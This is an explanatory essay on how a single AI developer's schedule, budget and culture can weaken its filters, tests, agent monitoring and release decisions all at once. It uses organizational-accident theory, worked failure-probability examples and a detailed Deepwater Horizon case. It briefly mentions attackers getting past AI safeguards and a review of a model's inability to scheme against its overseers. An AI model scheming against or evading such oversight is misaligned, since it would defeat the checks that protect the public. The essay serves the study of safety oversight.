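# One organization behind every AI safeguard: how a developer's incentives and culture can weaken all layers at once

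## Why one developer can weaken several safeguards at once

The developer, the company that trains an AI model, usually also runs the safeguards around it. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tests it before release, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors for misuse afterwards, so that if one layer fails, another may still prevent harm. These layers can be as technically different as a text filter and a lock on a server, but they usually share a budget, a schedule, managers and a standard for acceptable risk. A change in any of these can weaken several layers at once, even if nobody intends it.

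Engineers call the layered approach defense in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. Developers stack layers because no single one is good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

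If safeguard layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same occasion shrinks quickly as the developer adds layers. A common cause, meaning one condition that makes several layers fail or weaken together, makes joint failure more likely than it would be with independent layers. A common cause can be purely technical, as when several methods of shaping a model's behaviour depend on the same training pipeline. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) analyses this problem but not the surrounding organization.

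### The layers and who runs them

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a fairly detailed account of its own layers of safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It brings filters, attack testing, security, internal monitoring and risk reports into one company plan. Together with the safeguards listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it shows how the work is usually divided.

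| Layer | What it does | Who designs, pays for and runs it | Who judges whether it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation | The developer, to a description of good behaviour that it writes itself | The developer, with its own tests |
| Capability and alignment tests | Measure whether the model could help with, say, a weapon or a cyberattack, and whether it tends to deceive | The developer; outside testers sometimes take part | The developer, against thresholds that it sets |
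| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | The developer, which also grants exemptions to trusted users | The developer, with help from outsiders who earn rewards for finding gaps |
| Monitoring of agents | Records and reviews what AI systems do when they act on their own, including inside the company | The developer, partly with its own AI models as reviewers | The developer, in its own risk reports |
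| Security of model weights | Keeps the model's parameters from thieves and disloyal insiders | The developer | The developer; the research organization RAND's security levels offer a yardstick |
| Release decision | Settles whether the model goes out, and to whom | Senior management, sometimes with the board | Mostly the same people |
| Incident response | Stops an attack or malfunction, closes accounts, repairs the damage | The developer | The developer first; Californian law and an EU code of practice call for incident reports |

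Outsiders play a mostly limited role in this arrangement, and the developer decides what to do with their findings. Outside red teams, which simulate attacks, can find problems that staff miss, though limited access often hinders them. Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested external reviewer examine its risk reports once its models can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

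That makes the release decision an unusual layer, since it turns the results of all the others into an action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. Anthropic has an internal check for some cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to dangers that other models already pose.

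*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks generally left it unclear who held the final decision or a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores are for documents, so a company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention. Still, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) seems right that the same companies generally write the policies, run the evaluations and enforce the results, although this process is meant to restrain those companies' own release decisions.

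Some safeguards already do not depend on the developer. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs reagents, and controls on those materials work even if a developer's filters fail. This is one reason to ask what other safeguards outsiders could be responsible for.

Developers have recognized at least one form of the problem, in which insiders deliberately evade the rules. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from getting around a company's internal rules on model use. It does not unconditionally commit to following this recommendation if other developers do not. However, most of what is known about safeguards weakening together concerns ordinary decisions by people who thought they were doing their jobs.

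### Reason's account of organizational accidents

Much of that knowledge goes back to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) distinguishes individual accidents, in which the person or group that causes the accident is often also its victim, from organizational accidents, which have many causes at several levels of a company and can devastate people who had no part in its work. A fall from a ladder is an individual accident, and a reactor explosion is an organizational one. A reactor has many more defences than a person on a ladder, so no single error should be enough to cause an explosion.

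Reason describes two kinds of failure that let something through the defences. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers, and can lie unnoticed for years until some local event triggers them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares them to pathogens resident in a body. They lead people to make mistakes by creating time pressure, understaffing or fatigue at work, and they leave long-lasting weaknesses in the defences themselves, such as alarms that staff don't trust and procedures they can't follow. Reason adds that the decisions behind them need not be mistaken, so even a defensible budget can have this effect.

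At an AI developer, an engineer who sends out a faulty filter update commits an active failure. The latent condition is the earlier decision to have two people maintain the filter and to set aside no time for checking updates.

Reason drew the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Harm follows only when holes in many slices line up. People tend to read this familiar picture as one of bad luck. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on the metaphor in healthcare, describes weaknesses that open and close at random and align by chance. If the holes were random, adding another slice would nearly always be worthwhile.

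But Reason thought the holes were related. In a 1998 paper, he argued that a well-protected system has diverse defences and many departments look after them, so only something equally widespread can weaken them collectively. He proposed that safety culture could do this, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organization treats risk when no rule settles the matter. Where the culture is poor, front-line staff make more errors and break more rules, and poor maintenance, testing and training leave more lasting holes. Reason thought the most insidious effect was that people leave known gaps open. Before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the books of their Singapore office. The treasurer later explained that "there was always something else more pressing".

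The paper's claim that only culture can affect every slice looks too strong, because money and time also reach every department. Eight years earlier, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) traced latent failures to senior executives, whose job is largely to allocate money, equipment, people and time. A hiring freeze weakens a safety team even if its members care as much as they ever did. Culture has a different effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, warns against treating a safety culture as a component that an organization can install. Culture affects which safety actions are available to people and which count as legitimate, so it influences whether anyone can object to the freeze and be heard.

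### How a decision at the top reaches several barriers

One poor decision shows up differently in each department it reaches, so someone who looks at a single department sees a local problem. Reason wrote in 1990 that such a decision can appear in operations as too few staff or bad schedules, in training as missing skills, in maintenance as shoddy work and in procurement as defective equipment.

Suppose an AI developer's executives bring a release forward by six weeks and freeze hiring outside the product teams. The evaluation team tests an earlier version of the model because the final one will exist only days before launch. The filter team skips its second round of simulated attacks. The people who normally read the agent monitor's alerts are helping with the launch, so the alerts pile up. The security team postpones tighter access restrictions that would slow the engineers down. Each team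 leader's decision is sensible under the circumstances. But if a user now gets past the filter, they reach a model that nobody tested in its final version, while the monitor's alerts go unread.

An outside check that looks only at the model would miss most of this, since test scores do not show, for example, whether the team that produced them was understaffed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its overseers, argues that test results alone cannot justify releasing a system capable of severe harm. Results for one version do not carry over to later versions without strict control of changes, and developers update their models continually. The reviewers also want evidence about the process and the organization.

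The shared origin also matters for repairs. Reason distinguishes a general type of failure, such as deficient training, from the particular "tokens" in which it shows up. Fixing one filter bug removes a single token, but the lack of time that caused it can produce more until the filter team gets its time back. In the invented case, only the executives can make that change.

Reason's best numbers come from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. At least 92% of these were man-made, but operators initiated only about 8%. Most of the others began in maintenance or in organizational and managerial decisions. This is a good reason to look for causes beyond the operators. But by Reason's account, the institute sorted the causes into categories without tracing which had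 a common origin, so we can't tell from its analysis how often one decision weakened several barriers.

Reason acknowledged that the pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, after a particular accident. It would need indicators that people could check beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, takes up this problem by asking auditors to judge whether a company actively looks for its "latent pathogens", as well as check that safety policies exist.

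It is unclear whether any of this applies to AI companies. According to the publisher, the principles in Reason's 1997 book apply to banks as well as nuclear plants. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same slow drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but none of those industries trains AI models. They also chose their own three disasters because the records were unusually good, so those cases show how such failures unfold but not how often they happen. If anything, the differences seem to put AI developers at greater risk, because they are young companies that write their safety standards while already selling the product.

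### Four routes from the company to its safeguards

A condition inside the company can weaken several safeguards in at least four ways, which overlap in practice: production pressure, acceptance of deviations from standards, reliance on the same leaders' judgment, and warnings that are not passed on.

Production pressure is pressure from schedules, rivals, revenue or costs to do the work faster or more cheaply, and it drives the invented case above. Reason explained that production so often takes priority over safety because money spent on output has a fairly certain return and produces quick, clear feedback. The return on safety spending is uncertain because accidents depend partly on chance, and feedback is sparse and often misleading until something goes badly wrong.

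Even without deadline pressure, people can come to accept departures from a standard because nothing bad followed earlier ones. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalization of deviance. For example, a developer might release a filter with a known gap, see no harm, and release the next filter with the same gap and less discussion. Layered safeguards make it harder to learn from an uneventful release, because it looks the same whether every layer held, only one did, or nobody attacked. According to Barkett and colleagues, each generation of models that developers deploy without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

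A mistake by a developer's leaders can weaken every safeguard, even when each team has the time and money it wants. Before anyone builds a safeguard, somebody has to decide what it is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this step risk planning. This planning determines which impacts get attention, which tools people use, how they measure success and how much risk they will accept. If the leaders wrongly dismiss some kind of harm at this stage, the trainers collect no examples of it, the testers write no test for it, and the filters and monitors aren't set up to detect it. The harm can then pass through every layer even though each one works as designed. A process for finding unforeseen risks would be the natural correction, but most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on committing to one.

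Often, though, somebody in the company does know. Warnings go unheeded partly because safety staff, product staff and executives have different information and incentives, so a finding can sit in a document without reaching anyone who could act on it. Defense in depth adds to the difficulty because, as Reason pointed out in 1998, having many layers makes a system opaque to the people who run it. He also noted that almost no individual understands the whole of a complex system, so no one person can know about all the holes. When bad news does reach the top, executives may blame it on careless staff and then, according to the 1990 paper, support that explanation by listing the safety devices already in place. At an AI developer, that would be a list of the layers, and it would be just as long after a budget cut that had weakened every one of them.

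## What a shared organization does to the odds that every layer fails

A shared organization matters more the more often it makes the layers fail together. Dung and Mai give two extreme cases. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion occasions. If whatever defeats one technique also defeats the others, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Real layers are somewhere in between, and a short formula shows roughly where.

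### The formula and a worked example

Suppose that a developer is always in one of several states, such as "healthy" or "degraded", where degraded means rushed or short of staff. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, and let pᵢ(s) be the probability that layer i fails on a given occasion, such as an attack, while the developer is in that state. With n layers, the probability of joint failure is then:

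P(all fail) = Σₛ P(s) × p₁(s) × p₂(s) × … × pₙ(s)

The probability that every layer fails is the product of the layers' failure rates in each state, averaged over the states according to how often each occurs. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the layers have nothing in common except the state. If they also share a technical weakness, the true probability is probably higher.

Multiplying the layers' average failure rates can give a different result from the formula. For two layers, the formula's result minus this product is the covariance of their failure rates, which measures how much the rates rise and fall together from state to state. The covariance is zero if either layer fails equally often in every state, positive if both get worse in the same states, and negative if one improves as the other declines, as with an inspector who looks harder at a company in trouble. With more than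 two layers, multiplying the averages still underestimates the odds that every layer fails if they all get worse in the same states.

In an invented example, a developer is degraded 10% of the time and has four layers of safeguards. Each layer fails on 5% of occasions when the developer is healthy and on 50% when it is degraded, so its average failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. Multiplying four of these averages gives about 0.00008, or one joint failure in 12,000 occasions. Calculating the joint failure rate for each state and then taking the weighted average gives 0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.0063. That is one in 160, about 77 times higher. Healthy periods contribute less than a thousandth of this joint failure rate.

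Now suppose the developer wants to add a fifth layer.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, developer healthy | Chance that all fail, developer degraded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four internal layers | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 16 | 0.0063 |
| Five internal layers | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 32 | 0.0031 |
| Four internal layers, plus an outside layer that relies on the developer's information and fails 5% of the time when the developer is healthy and 40% when it is degraded | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 40 | 0.0025 |
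| Four internal layers, plus an outside layer that fails 9.5% of the time whatever state the developer is in | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 170 | 0.0006 |

Another internal layer only halves the risk, because it fails about half the time when the developer needs it. At this rate, it would take eleven internal layers to get below the figure the shortcut gave for four. A fully independent outside layer has the same average failure rate as an internal one, but it cuts the risk by a factor of more than ten because it doesn't get worse when the others do.

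The outside layer that relies on the developer's information fails less often on average than the independent one, only 8.5% of the time, but with it all the layers are about four times as likely to fail together. So a layer's average performance is a poor guide to what it adds, and it matters a great deal what an outside body has to take on trust.

The developer could also reduce how often it is degraded. Cutting that from 10% of the time to 5% would lower the risk with four layers to about 0.0031, the same as adding a fifth internal layer.

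### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with the same problem in pumps, valves and generators. Their simplest tool is the beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. Suppose each of m identical pumps fails with probability Q. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of those failures whose cause disables all the pumps at once. The chance that all m pumps fail is then ((1 − β)Q)ᵐ + βQ.

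The second term usually dominates. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If β is 10%, they fail together more than once in 1,000, and adding a third pump hardly helps. The method is appealing because an engineer needs only one extra number, which comes from failure records.

This simple model assumes that a shared cause either disables every layer or has no effect, whereas an overworked organization usually weakens its safeguards without disabling them. In the worked example, a β of about 6.5% gives the correct joint failure rate for four layers. With the same β, however, the model gives a risk reduction of about 1% from adding a fifth internal layer, when the correct figure is 50%. For two layers, it gives a joint failure rate of 0.014, when the correct rate is 0.027.

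Partial failures are also common in practice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020 in the database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The whole redundant group failed in only 69 of them. Analysts now mostly use refinements such as alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on.

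A single β also combines failures from all causes. Ma and colleagues describe a newer version of the alpha factor that separates causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. For one class of motor-driven pumps, the estimated share of failures that disable two pumps at once is about 1.1% over all causes, but 1.9% for human causes and 3.5% for environmental ones.

Management isn't among the five groups, so these records, like the nuclear industry's root-cause categories, don't show when two failures go back to the same budget cut. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear categories also often don't match the failings by plant operators that the regulator wants to assess. For digital control systems, where one fault can affect equipment with quite different functions, they recommend that analysts model known dependencies explicitly instead of folding them into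 a common-cause parameter. An AI developer's filters, tests and monitors are just as dissimilar, so it makes sense to model the organization explicitly too.

### Putting the organization into a risk model

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, did this for offshore oil platforms in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, published in *Science* in 1990. In a standard probabilistic risk analysis, engineers list the ways a system can fail, then calculate the overall risk from the failure probabilities of its components and operators. Paté-Cornell added an earlier step, assigning probabilities to the organization's errors and to their effects on the components, so that she could estimate how much safer a platform would become if the organization improved. Her method has the same structure as the formula above, with an undetected design error, for example,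 in place of the degraded state.

Risk analysts often assume that an offshore platform's designers followed the norms and that its builders followed the design. The main remaining risk is then that something, such as an extreme storm, will put far more load on the platform than its designers allowed for. In *Management Errors and System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992) found that these overloads made up only about 5% of the probability of failure for jacket-type platforms, which stand on a steel frame fixed to the seabed. They linked the failure probability to errors in design, construction and operation, and calculated that better design review would add more safety for the money than reinforcing the structure.

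Similarly, a developer that tests each safeguard in the form its designers intended, and combines the results, may be measuring only a small part of its risk. However, the 5% figure can't be applied directly to AI. Engineers know a lot about waves and steel, which is partly why so little of the platform risk comes from unexpected loads. AI developers know much less about what their next model will be able to do or who will attack it, so conditions beyond what the safeguards were designed for could account for a much larger share of the risk. Paté-Cornell also called her estimates of the benefits coarse.

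She later applied the same framework to the fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988. In *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident*, she traced the fire to an accumulation of errors and questionable decisions, most of them rooted in the organization's structure, procedures and culture.

### When people know there is a backup

When a design will be reviewed, the designer may take less care, and the reviewer may assume that the designer was careful. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that each layer's failure rate depends only on the state of the organization, not on how many other layers there are. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can backfire for this and other reasons. He was writing about the rush to post more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of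 September 11, 2001.

Sagan described three ways this can happen. One is that an added component can itself make the whole system fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his example of aircraft engines, in which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If failures are rare, two engines are slightly safer than one, but three are more dangerous than one, because each extra engine is another possible source of fire. With guards, the equivalent is an infiltrator. At an AI developer, it might be a monitoring system that needs access to everything it monitors and so gives a thief a new way in.

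Sagan's other two mechanisms arise because people know there is a backup. In social shirking, people put in less effort because they believe that others will make up for it. In overcompensation, extra safety encourages an organization to do something riskier. Sagan's main example is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would keep a rubber seal, called an O-ring, from closing a joint. Four senior managers there at first supported a delay. In his account, they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold stiffened both rings.

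The same thing could happen at an AI developer without anybody being careless. Under a frontier safety framework, stronger safeguards allow a company to release a more capable model, which is reasonable if the company knows how much protection the safeguards provide. If the developer in the worked example multiplied its average failure rates, it would accept the extra danger of a more capable model while relying on safeguards that fail 77 times as often as it thinks.

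Sagan's critics mostly accept that these effects exist but dispute their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that there were no public data on how strong they are, and that small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The guard force is most effective with two guards, at about 84%, and is useless with six. If each added guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

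Bunn also gives reasons why more people can make each person more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task, so no insider does one alone. At a developer, five people looking after a filter could perhaps check each other's work, which two overstretched people can't really do. But Bunn warns that adding people in a hurry can bring longer shifts, weaker background checks and less training, and cites some evidence that all of this happened at US plants after 2001.

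Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thinks that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He usefully distinguishes cascading failures, where one component brings down another, from failures with a common external cause. The engine fire is a cascade, but a rushed organization is a common external cause, so Sagan's engine arithmetic doesn't apply to it. In the worked example, an extra internal layer always helps, though by less than one would expect.

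Simulation gives some support to both sides. Ghaffarzadegan (2007), in *How a System Backfires*, modelled a country that keeps hiring guards until it feels secure. Security rose at first, then fell because the number of infiltrators grew faster than the capacity to supervise the guards. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline on its own, but it left the system in a critical state where a shared failure could easily do damage. Ghaffarzadegan used simulation because real security data are hard to get, so these results depend on assumed relationships.

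### The numbers nobody has for AI

Applying the formula to a real developer requires P(s), the share of time the company spends in each state. There is no agreed definition of a degraded AI developer, let alone a record of how often developers are in that state. Staffing, overtime and skipped tests might all be part of the definition, but nobody knows how strongly any of them affects safeguards.

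The failure rates within each state are just as hard to find. Developers measure how often attackers get past a particular filter, but they usually run planned tests when the responsible team is ready. If the developer in the example tested only in healthy periods, it would measure a 5% failure rate for each layer and multiply the rates to get one joint failure in 160,000 occasions, which understates the true risk by a factor of about a thousand. Cutting the healthy failure rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the overall risk by only about a tenth of a percent. The degraded rate matters far more, since the overall risk is about 30 times higher if that rate is 70% than if it is 30%.

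Average failure rates are of little use to a developer who doesn't know how the layers' failures are related. Four layers that each fail 9.5% of the time could all fail together anywhere between 0.008% and 9.5% of the time, assuming that one layer's failure never makes the others less likely to fail. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques on seven possible ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. One is organizational: a low willingness to pay the "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe. But their analysis is theoretical, and they stress that it is inherently uncertain whether different techniques would fail in the same new circumstances.

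Nuclear engineers have records of common-cause events to count, but Ma and colleagues worry about running out of data because the number of events fell from 164 in the five years from 1997 to 13 in the four years from 2017. Their estimates combine 15 years of records from equipment that changes slowly. AI developers have no comparable public database, and they replace models and filters so often that a three-year-old record may describe a system that no longer exists.

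Unlike pumps, AI safeguards also face deliberate attacks. Bunn notes that a safety system must withstand accidents, whereas a security system faces people who look for attacks its designers missed. A filter's failure rate therefore depends on who is attacking, and a clever attacker might wait until the developer is busy with a launch. The developer would then be degraded during more than 10% of attacks, even if it is degraded only 10% of the time.

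Some of this should be measurable. Bunn suggested testing how the size of a nuclear plant's guard force affects its performance by staging mock attacks designed by people outside the force. He acknowledged that guards behave differently when they know a test is coming. An AI developer could let outsiders attack all its layers together, without warning, in both launch weeks and quiet ones, and record which layers held each time. That would give rough failure rates for each state and show directly whether the layers fail together.

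## How time and cost pressure weakened each barrier at Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas got past every barrier in the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, and the leak became the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Investigators established who weakened which barrier, and sometimes the minute it happened, so the accident shows in unusual detail how barriers can fail together. Several companies ran the barriers, so it also tests whether dividing the work was enough to make them independent.

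### Rasmussen's model of drift

Thirteen years earlier, Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) described how layers of defence can decay together. Rasmussen pictured a company's work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the company goes broke, beyond another the workload is more than people will accept, and beyond the last the work is no longer safe. People constantly make small changes in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers push the work away from bankruptcy, and the people doing it prefer whatever takes less effort. Both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary, so the small changes add up to a drift in that direction.

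Like Reason, Rasmussen noted that having several defences hides the gaps in any one of them. How close one person's shortcut comes to causing an accident therefore depends on what people in other departments have skipped. He concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time". One of his examples was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who planned its cargo, passenger numbers, harbour and timetable had each tried to save costs in their own area. Once defences have weakened like this, an ordinary slip can set off an accident, and if that slip doesn't happen, another probably will.

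Rasmussen drew this pattern partly from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and those reports can't show how often companies drift and then stop in time. The model also doesn't measure how far a company is from the boundary. But it does suggest looking for decisions at Macondo that seemed reasonable because the people making them were counting on another barrier.

### The well and its three barriers

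Macondo's oil and gas lay at high pressure under about 5,000 feet of water and 13,000 feet of rock. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011), identified three barriers that could have held them back: the cement at the bottom of the well, the drilling mud and the blowout preventer. Drilling mud is a dense fluid whose weight pushes down against the oil and gas. The blowout preventer is a stack of huge valves on the seabed that can close the well in an emergency.

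BP designed the well and gave the instructions. Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. Only seven of the 126 people on board worked for BP.

According to the Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), BP had planned to spend $96 million on the Macondo well and had already spent more than $142 million. The work was at least 38 days late, and the rig cost BP about $1 million a day, including fuel and services. Macondo was in the worst 10% of comparable wells for both cost and speed.

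### The cement

BP's difficulties with the cement began on April 9, when the pressure of the drilling mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the well and mud leaked into the cracks. The crew plugged them, and BP stopped drilling 1,840 feet short of its target. From then on, its engineers concentrated on avoiding another leak.

The engineers next had to line the lowest part of the well with steel pipe, called casing. They could install a "long string", one continuous pipe up to the seabed, or a "liner", a shorter pipe hanging from the casing already in place. A liner would be easier to cement but theoretically more likely to leak over the life of the well. The engineers switched to a liner when computer models suggested that they couldn't reliably cement a long string. Others at BP resisted, an in-house expert corrected some of the models' inputs, and the team went back to the long string.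 The Commission couldn't tell whether this choice contributed directly to the blowout, and did not list it among the decisions that may have saved time. But the long string was harder to cement well, so everyone should have been more suspicious of the result.

Cement has to fill the gap between the casing and the rock evenly, so crews fit the casing with centralizers that hold it in the middle of the hole. BP's design called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the type BP preferred. When a Halliburton simulation predicted that six would leave channels in the cement, a BP engineering manager had 15 more flown out. John Guide, who ran the well's operations from shore, objected that they were the wrong type, would take ten hours to install and might jam on the way down. BP used the six, although it could have waited for more of the type it wanted. One of its engineers, Brett Cocales,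 wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that they would probably be fine and that he would rather repair bad cement later than get the casing stuck. As Rasmussen's model predicts, Cocales accepted a weaker barrier partly because a later step could make up for it.

The cement job involved several compromises to protect the fragile rock. The crew circulated about 350 barrels of mud beforehand, though cleaning the whole well would have taken 2,760. BP had the cement pumped slowly and used only about 60 barrels, enough to reach 500 feet above the highest oil- or gas-bearing rock, although its own guideline was 1,000 feet. All of these choices made another leak into the rock less likely and a poor seal more likely. BP doesn't seem to have made them mainly to save money. The Commission found no sign that anyone at BP had formally analysed their combined effect.

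To reduce the weight on the rock, BP and Halliburton also chose cement full of tiny nitrogen bubbles, which is only sound if the bubbles stay small and separate until it sets. Two Halliburton laboratory tests in February indicated that the mixture was unstable. Halliburton sent BP the results of one without comment, and BP doesn't seem to have examined them. A test in April also failed. Halliburton then ran another with twice the preparation time for the sample and got an arguably good result. But this test takes 48 hours, and Halliburton finished pumping the cement before it ended. It sent BP the result six days after the blowout. Halliburton, perhaps with BP, could have waited for the result or redesigned the mixture, and either would have taken longer.

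### The tests of the cement

Technicians from another contractor, Schlumberger, were on the rig to run a cement log, which uses sound to check how well cement has bonded to the casing. On the morning of April 20, BP's team sent them home without having them run it. The team had decided beforehand to rely mainly on whether any mud or cement leaked into the rock during the job, and none had. This suggested that the rock had held, but it gave little evidence of where the cement had gone or whether its bubbles had stayed stable.

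A log might not have shown whether the cement was sound. It works better once cement has fully set, and many companies wait until a later phase to run one. It can't check the cement inside the lowest part of the casing, which the oil and gas apparently also got through. Still, the Commission thought BP should have run a log or looked for equivalent evidence, and BP's own investigators agreed.

That left the negative pressure test as the only direct check on the cement at the bottom. The crew lowers the pressure in the well to what it will be once the mud is gone, then closes the pipe and watches. If the pressure rises or fluid flows out, the well is leaking. On the evening of April 20, the crew released the pressure three times, and each time it climbed back, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch.

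BP's two senior men on the rig said that Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor who died that night, attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a closed valve pressed on the fluid below. Everyone who later discussed this with the Chief Counsel's team agreed that there is no such effect. One of the BP men insisted on repeating the test through a different pipe, where nothing flowed for 30 minutes. The pressure in the original pipe was still 1,400 psi, but at 8 p.m. they declared the test a success.

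The second pipe may have been clogged. BP had used an unusual fluid for the test, made from leftover materials, so that it could dump them at sea instead of disposing of them on shore as hazardous waste. Nobody had thoroughly tested the mixture for this purpose, and an ordinary fluid would have been safer. The test may also have damaged the cement. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that any bubble-filled cement left inside the bottom of the casing would probably have been too weak to withstand the test.

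The safer course was to stop and find out why the two pipes showed different pressures, though repairing the cement could have taken many days. Neither BP nor Transocean had a procedure for interpreting the test, and no policy required BP's men to call the engineers on shore, so they didn't call. Two BP managers with engineering training were on the rig that evening, on a visit meant partly to recognize the crew's good performance. When one of them, Pat O'Bryan, read about the bladder effect several days later, he replied with several lines of question marks.

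### The mud, the crew and the blowout preventer

A leak in the cement was dangerous mainly because BP was about to remove the mud. The rig's work was finished, but before it could leave, the crew had to replace the mud in the riser, the pipe connecting the rig to the seabed, with much lighter seawater. The crew had already done the same in the top 3,300 feet of the well below the seabed. BP planned to set a second cement plug only after replacing the mud in the riser. Until then, the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier inside the well, because the blowout preventer had to be open.

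BP wanted the plug that deep so that it could hang enough pipe above it to lock the casing in place. A BP specialist had recommended a depth of about 1,300 feet, which would have left more mud in the well. The team could also have set the plug before removing the mud from the riser, or added a mechanical plug. The Commission found no apparent reason for not doing either. The procedure had changed repeatedly in the last eight days without a formal risk assessment. The drilling regulator, which also had a financial incentive to promote drilling, approved the deep plug in less than 90 minutes.

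The crew began removing the mud at 8:02 p.m. Transocean's drillers were responsible for noticing if oil or gas entered the well, and an employee of a Halliburton subsidiary monitored the same kind of data. The most reliable way to detect oil or gas entering is to compare how much fluid goes into the well with how much comes out. But the crew made this comparison hard by moving fluid between tanks and later sending it straight overboard. Keeping the fluid in the monitored tanks would have been safer but slower.

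From about 9:01, drill pipe pressure rose while the pumps ran at a constant rate, which was a warning sign. It rose again when the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes, and nobody seems to have noticed. At about 9:30, the driller noticed a strange difference in pressure and stopped the pumps, but he didn't close the well. Mud poured onto the rig floor about ten minutes later, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

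Gas was already above the blowout preventer when the crew activated it. The device's automatic emergency system also failed to seal the well. Later tests found a low battery in one of its two control units and a faulty valve in the other, faults that would have disabled the automatic system if they were already present on April 20. Transocean had not recertified major parts of the device since 2000, although regulations called for a full inspection every three to five years. Such an inspection can take 90 days or more and usually requires a dock, and the rig had not been in one for nine years. Transocean maintained that it was better to repair parts when they showed wear.

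This long postponement resembles the slow drift in Rasmussen's model more than the rushed decisions of the last week do. Its effect on the accident is uncertain because forensic tests were unfinished when the Chief Counsel's team reported. The team thought the eleven men would have died whatever the condition of the blowout preventer.

### Nine decisions by three companies

The Commission listed nine decisions that increased risk while potentially saving time. It found that a less risky alternative was available in every case.

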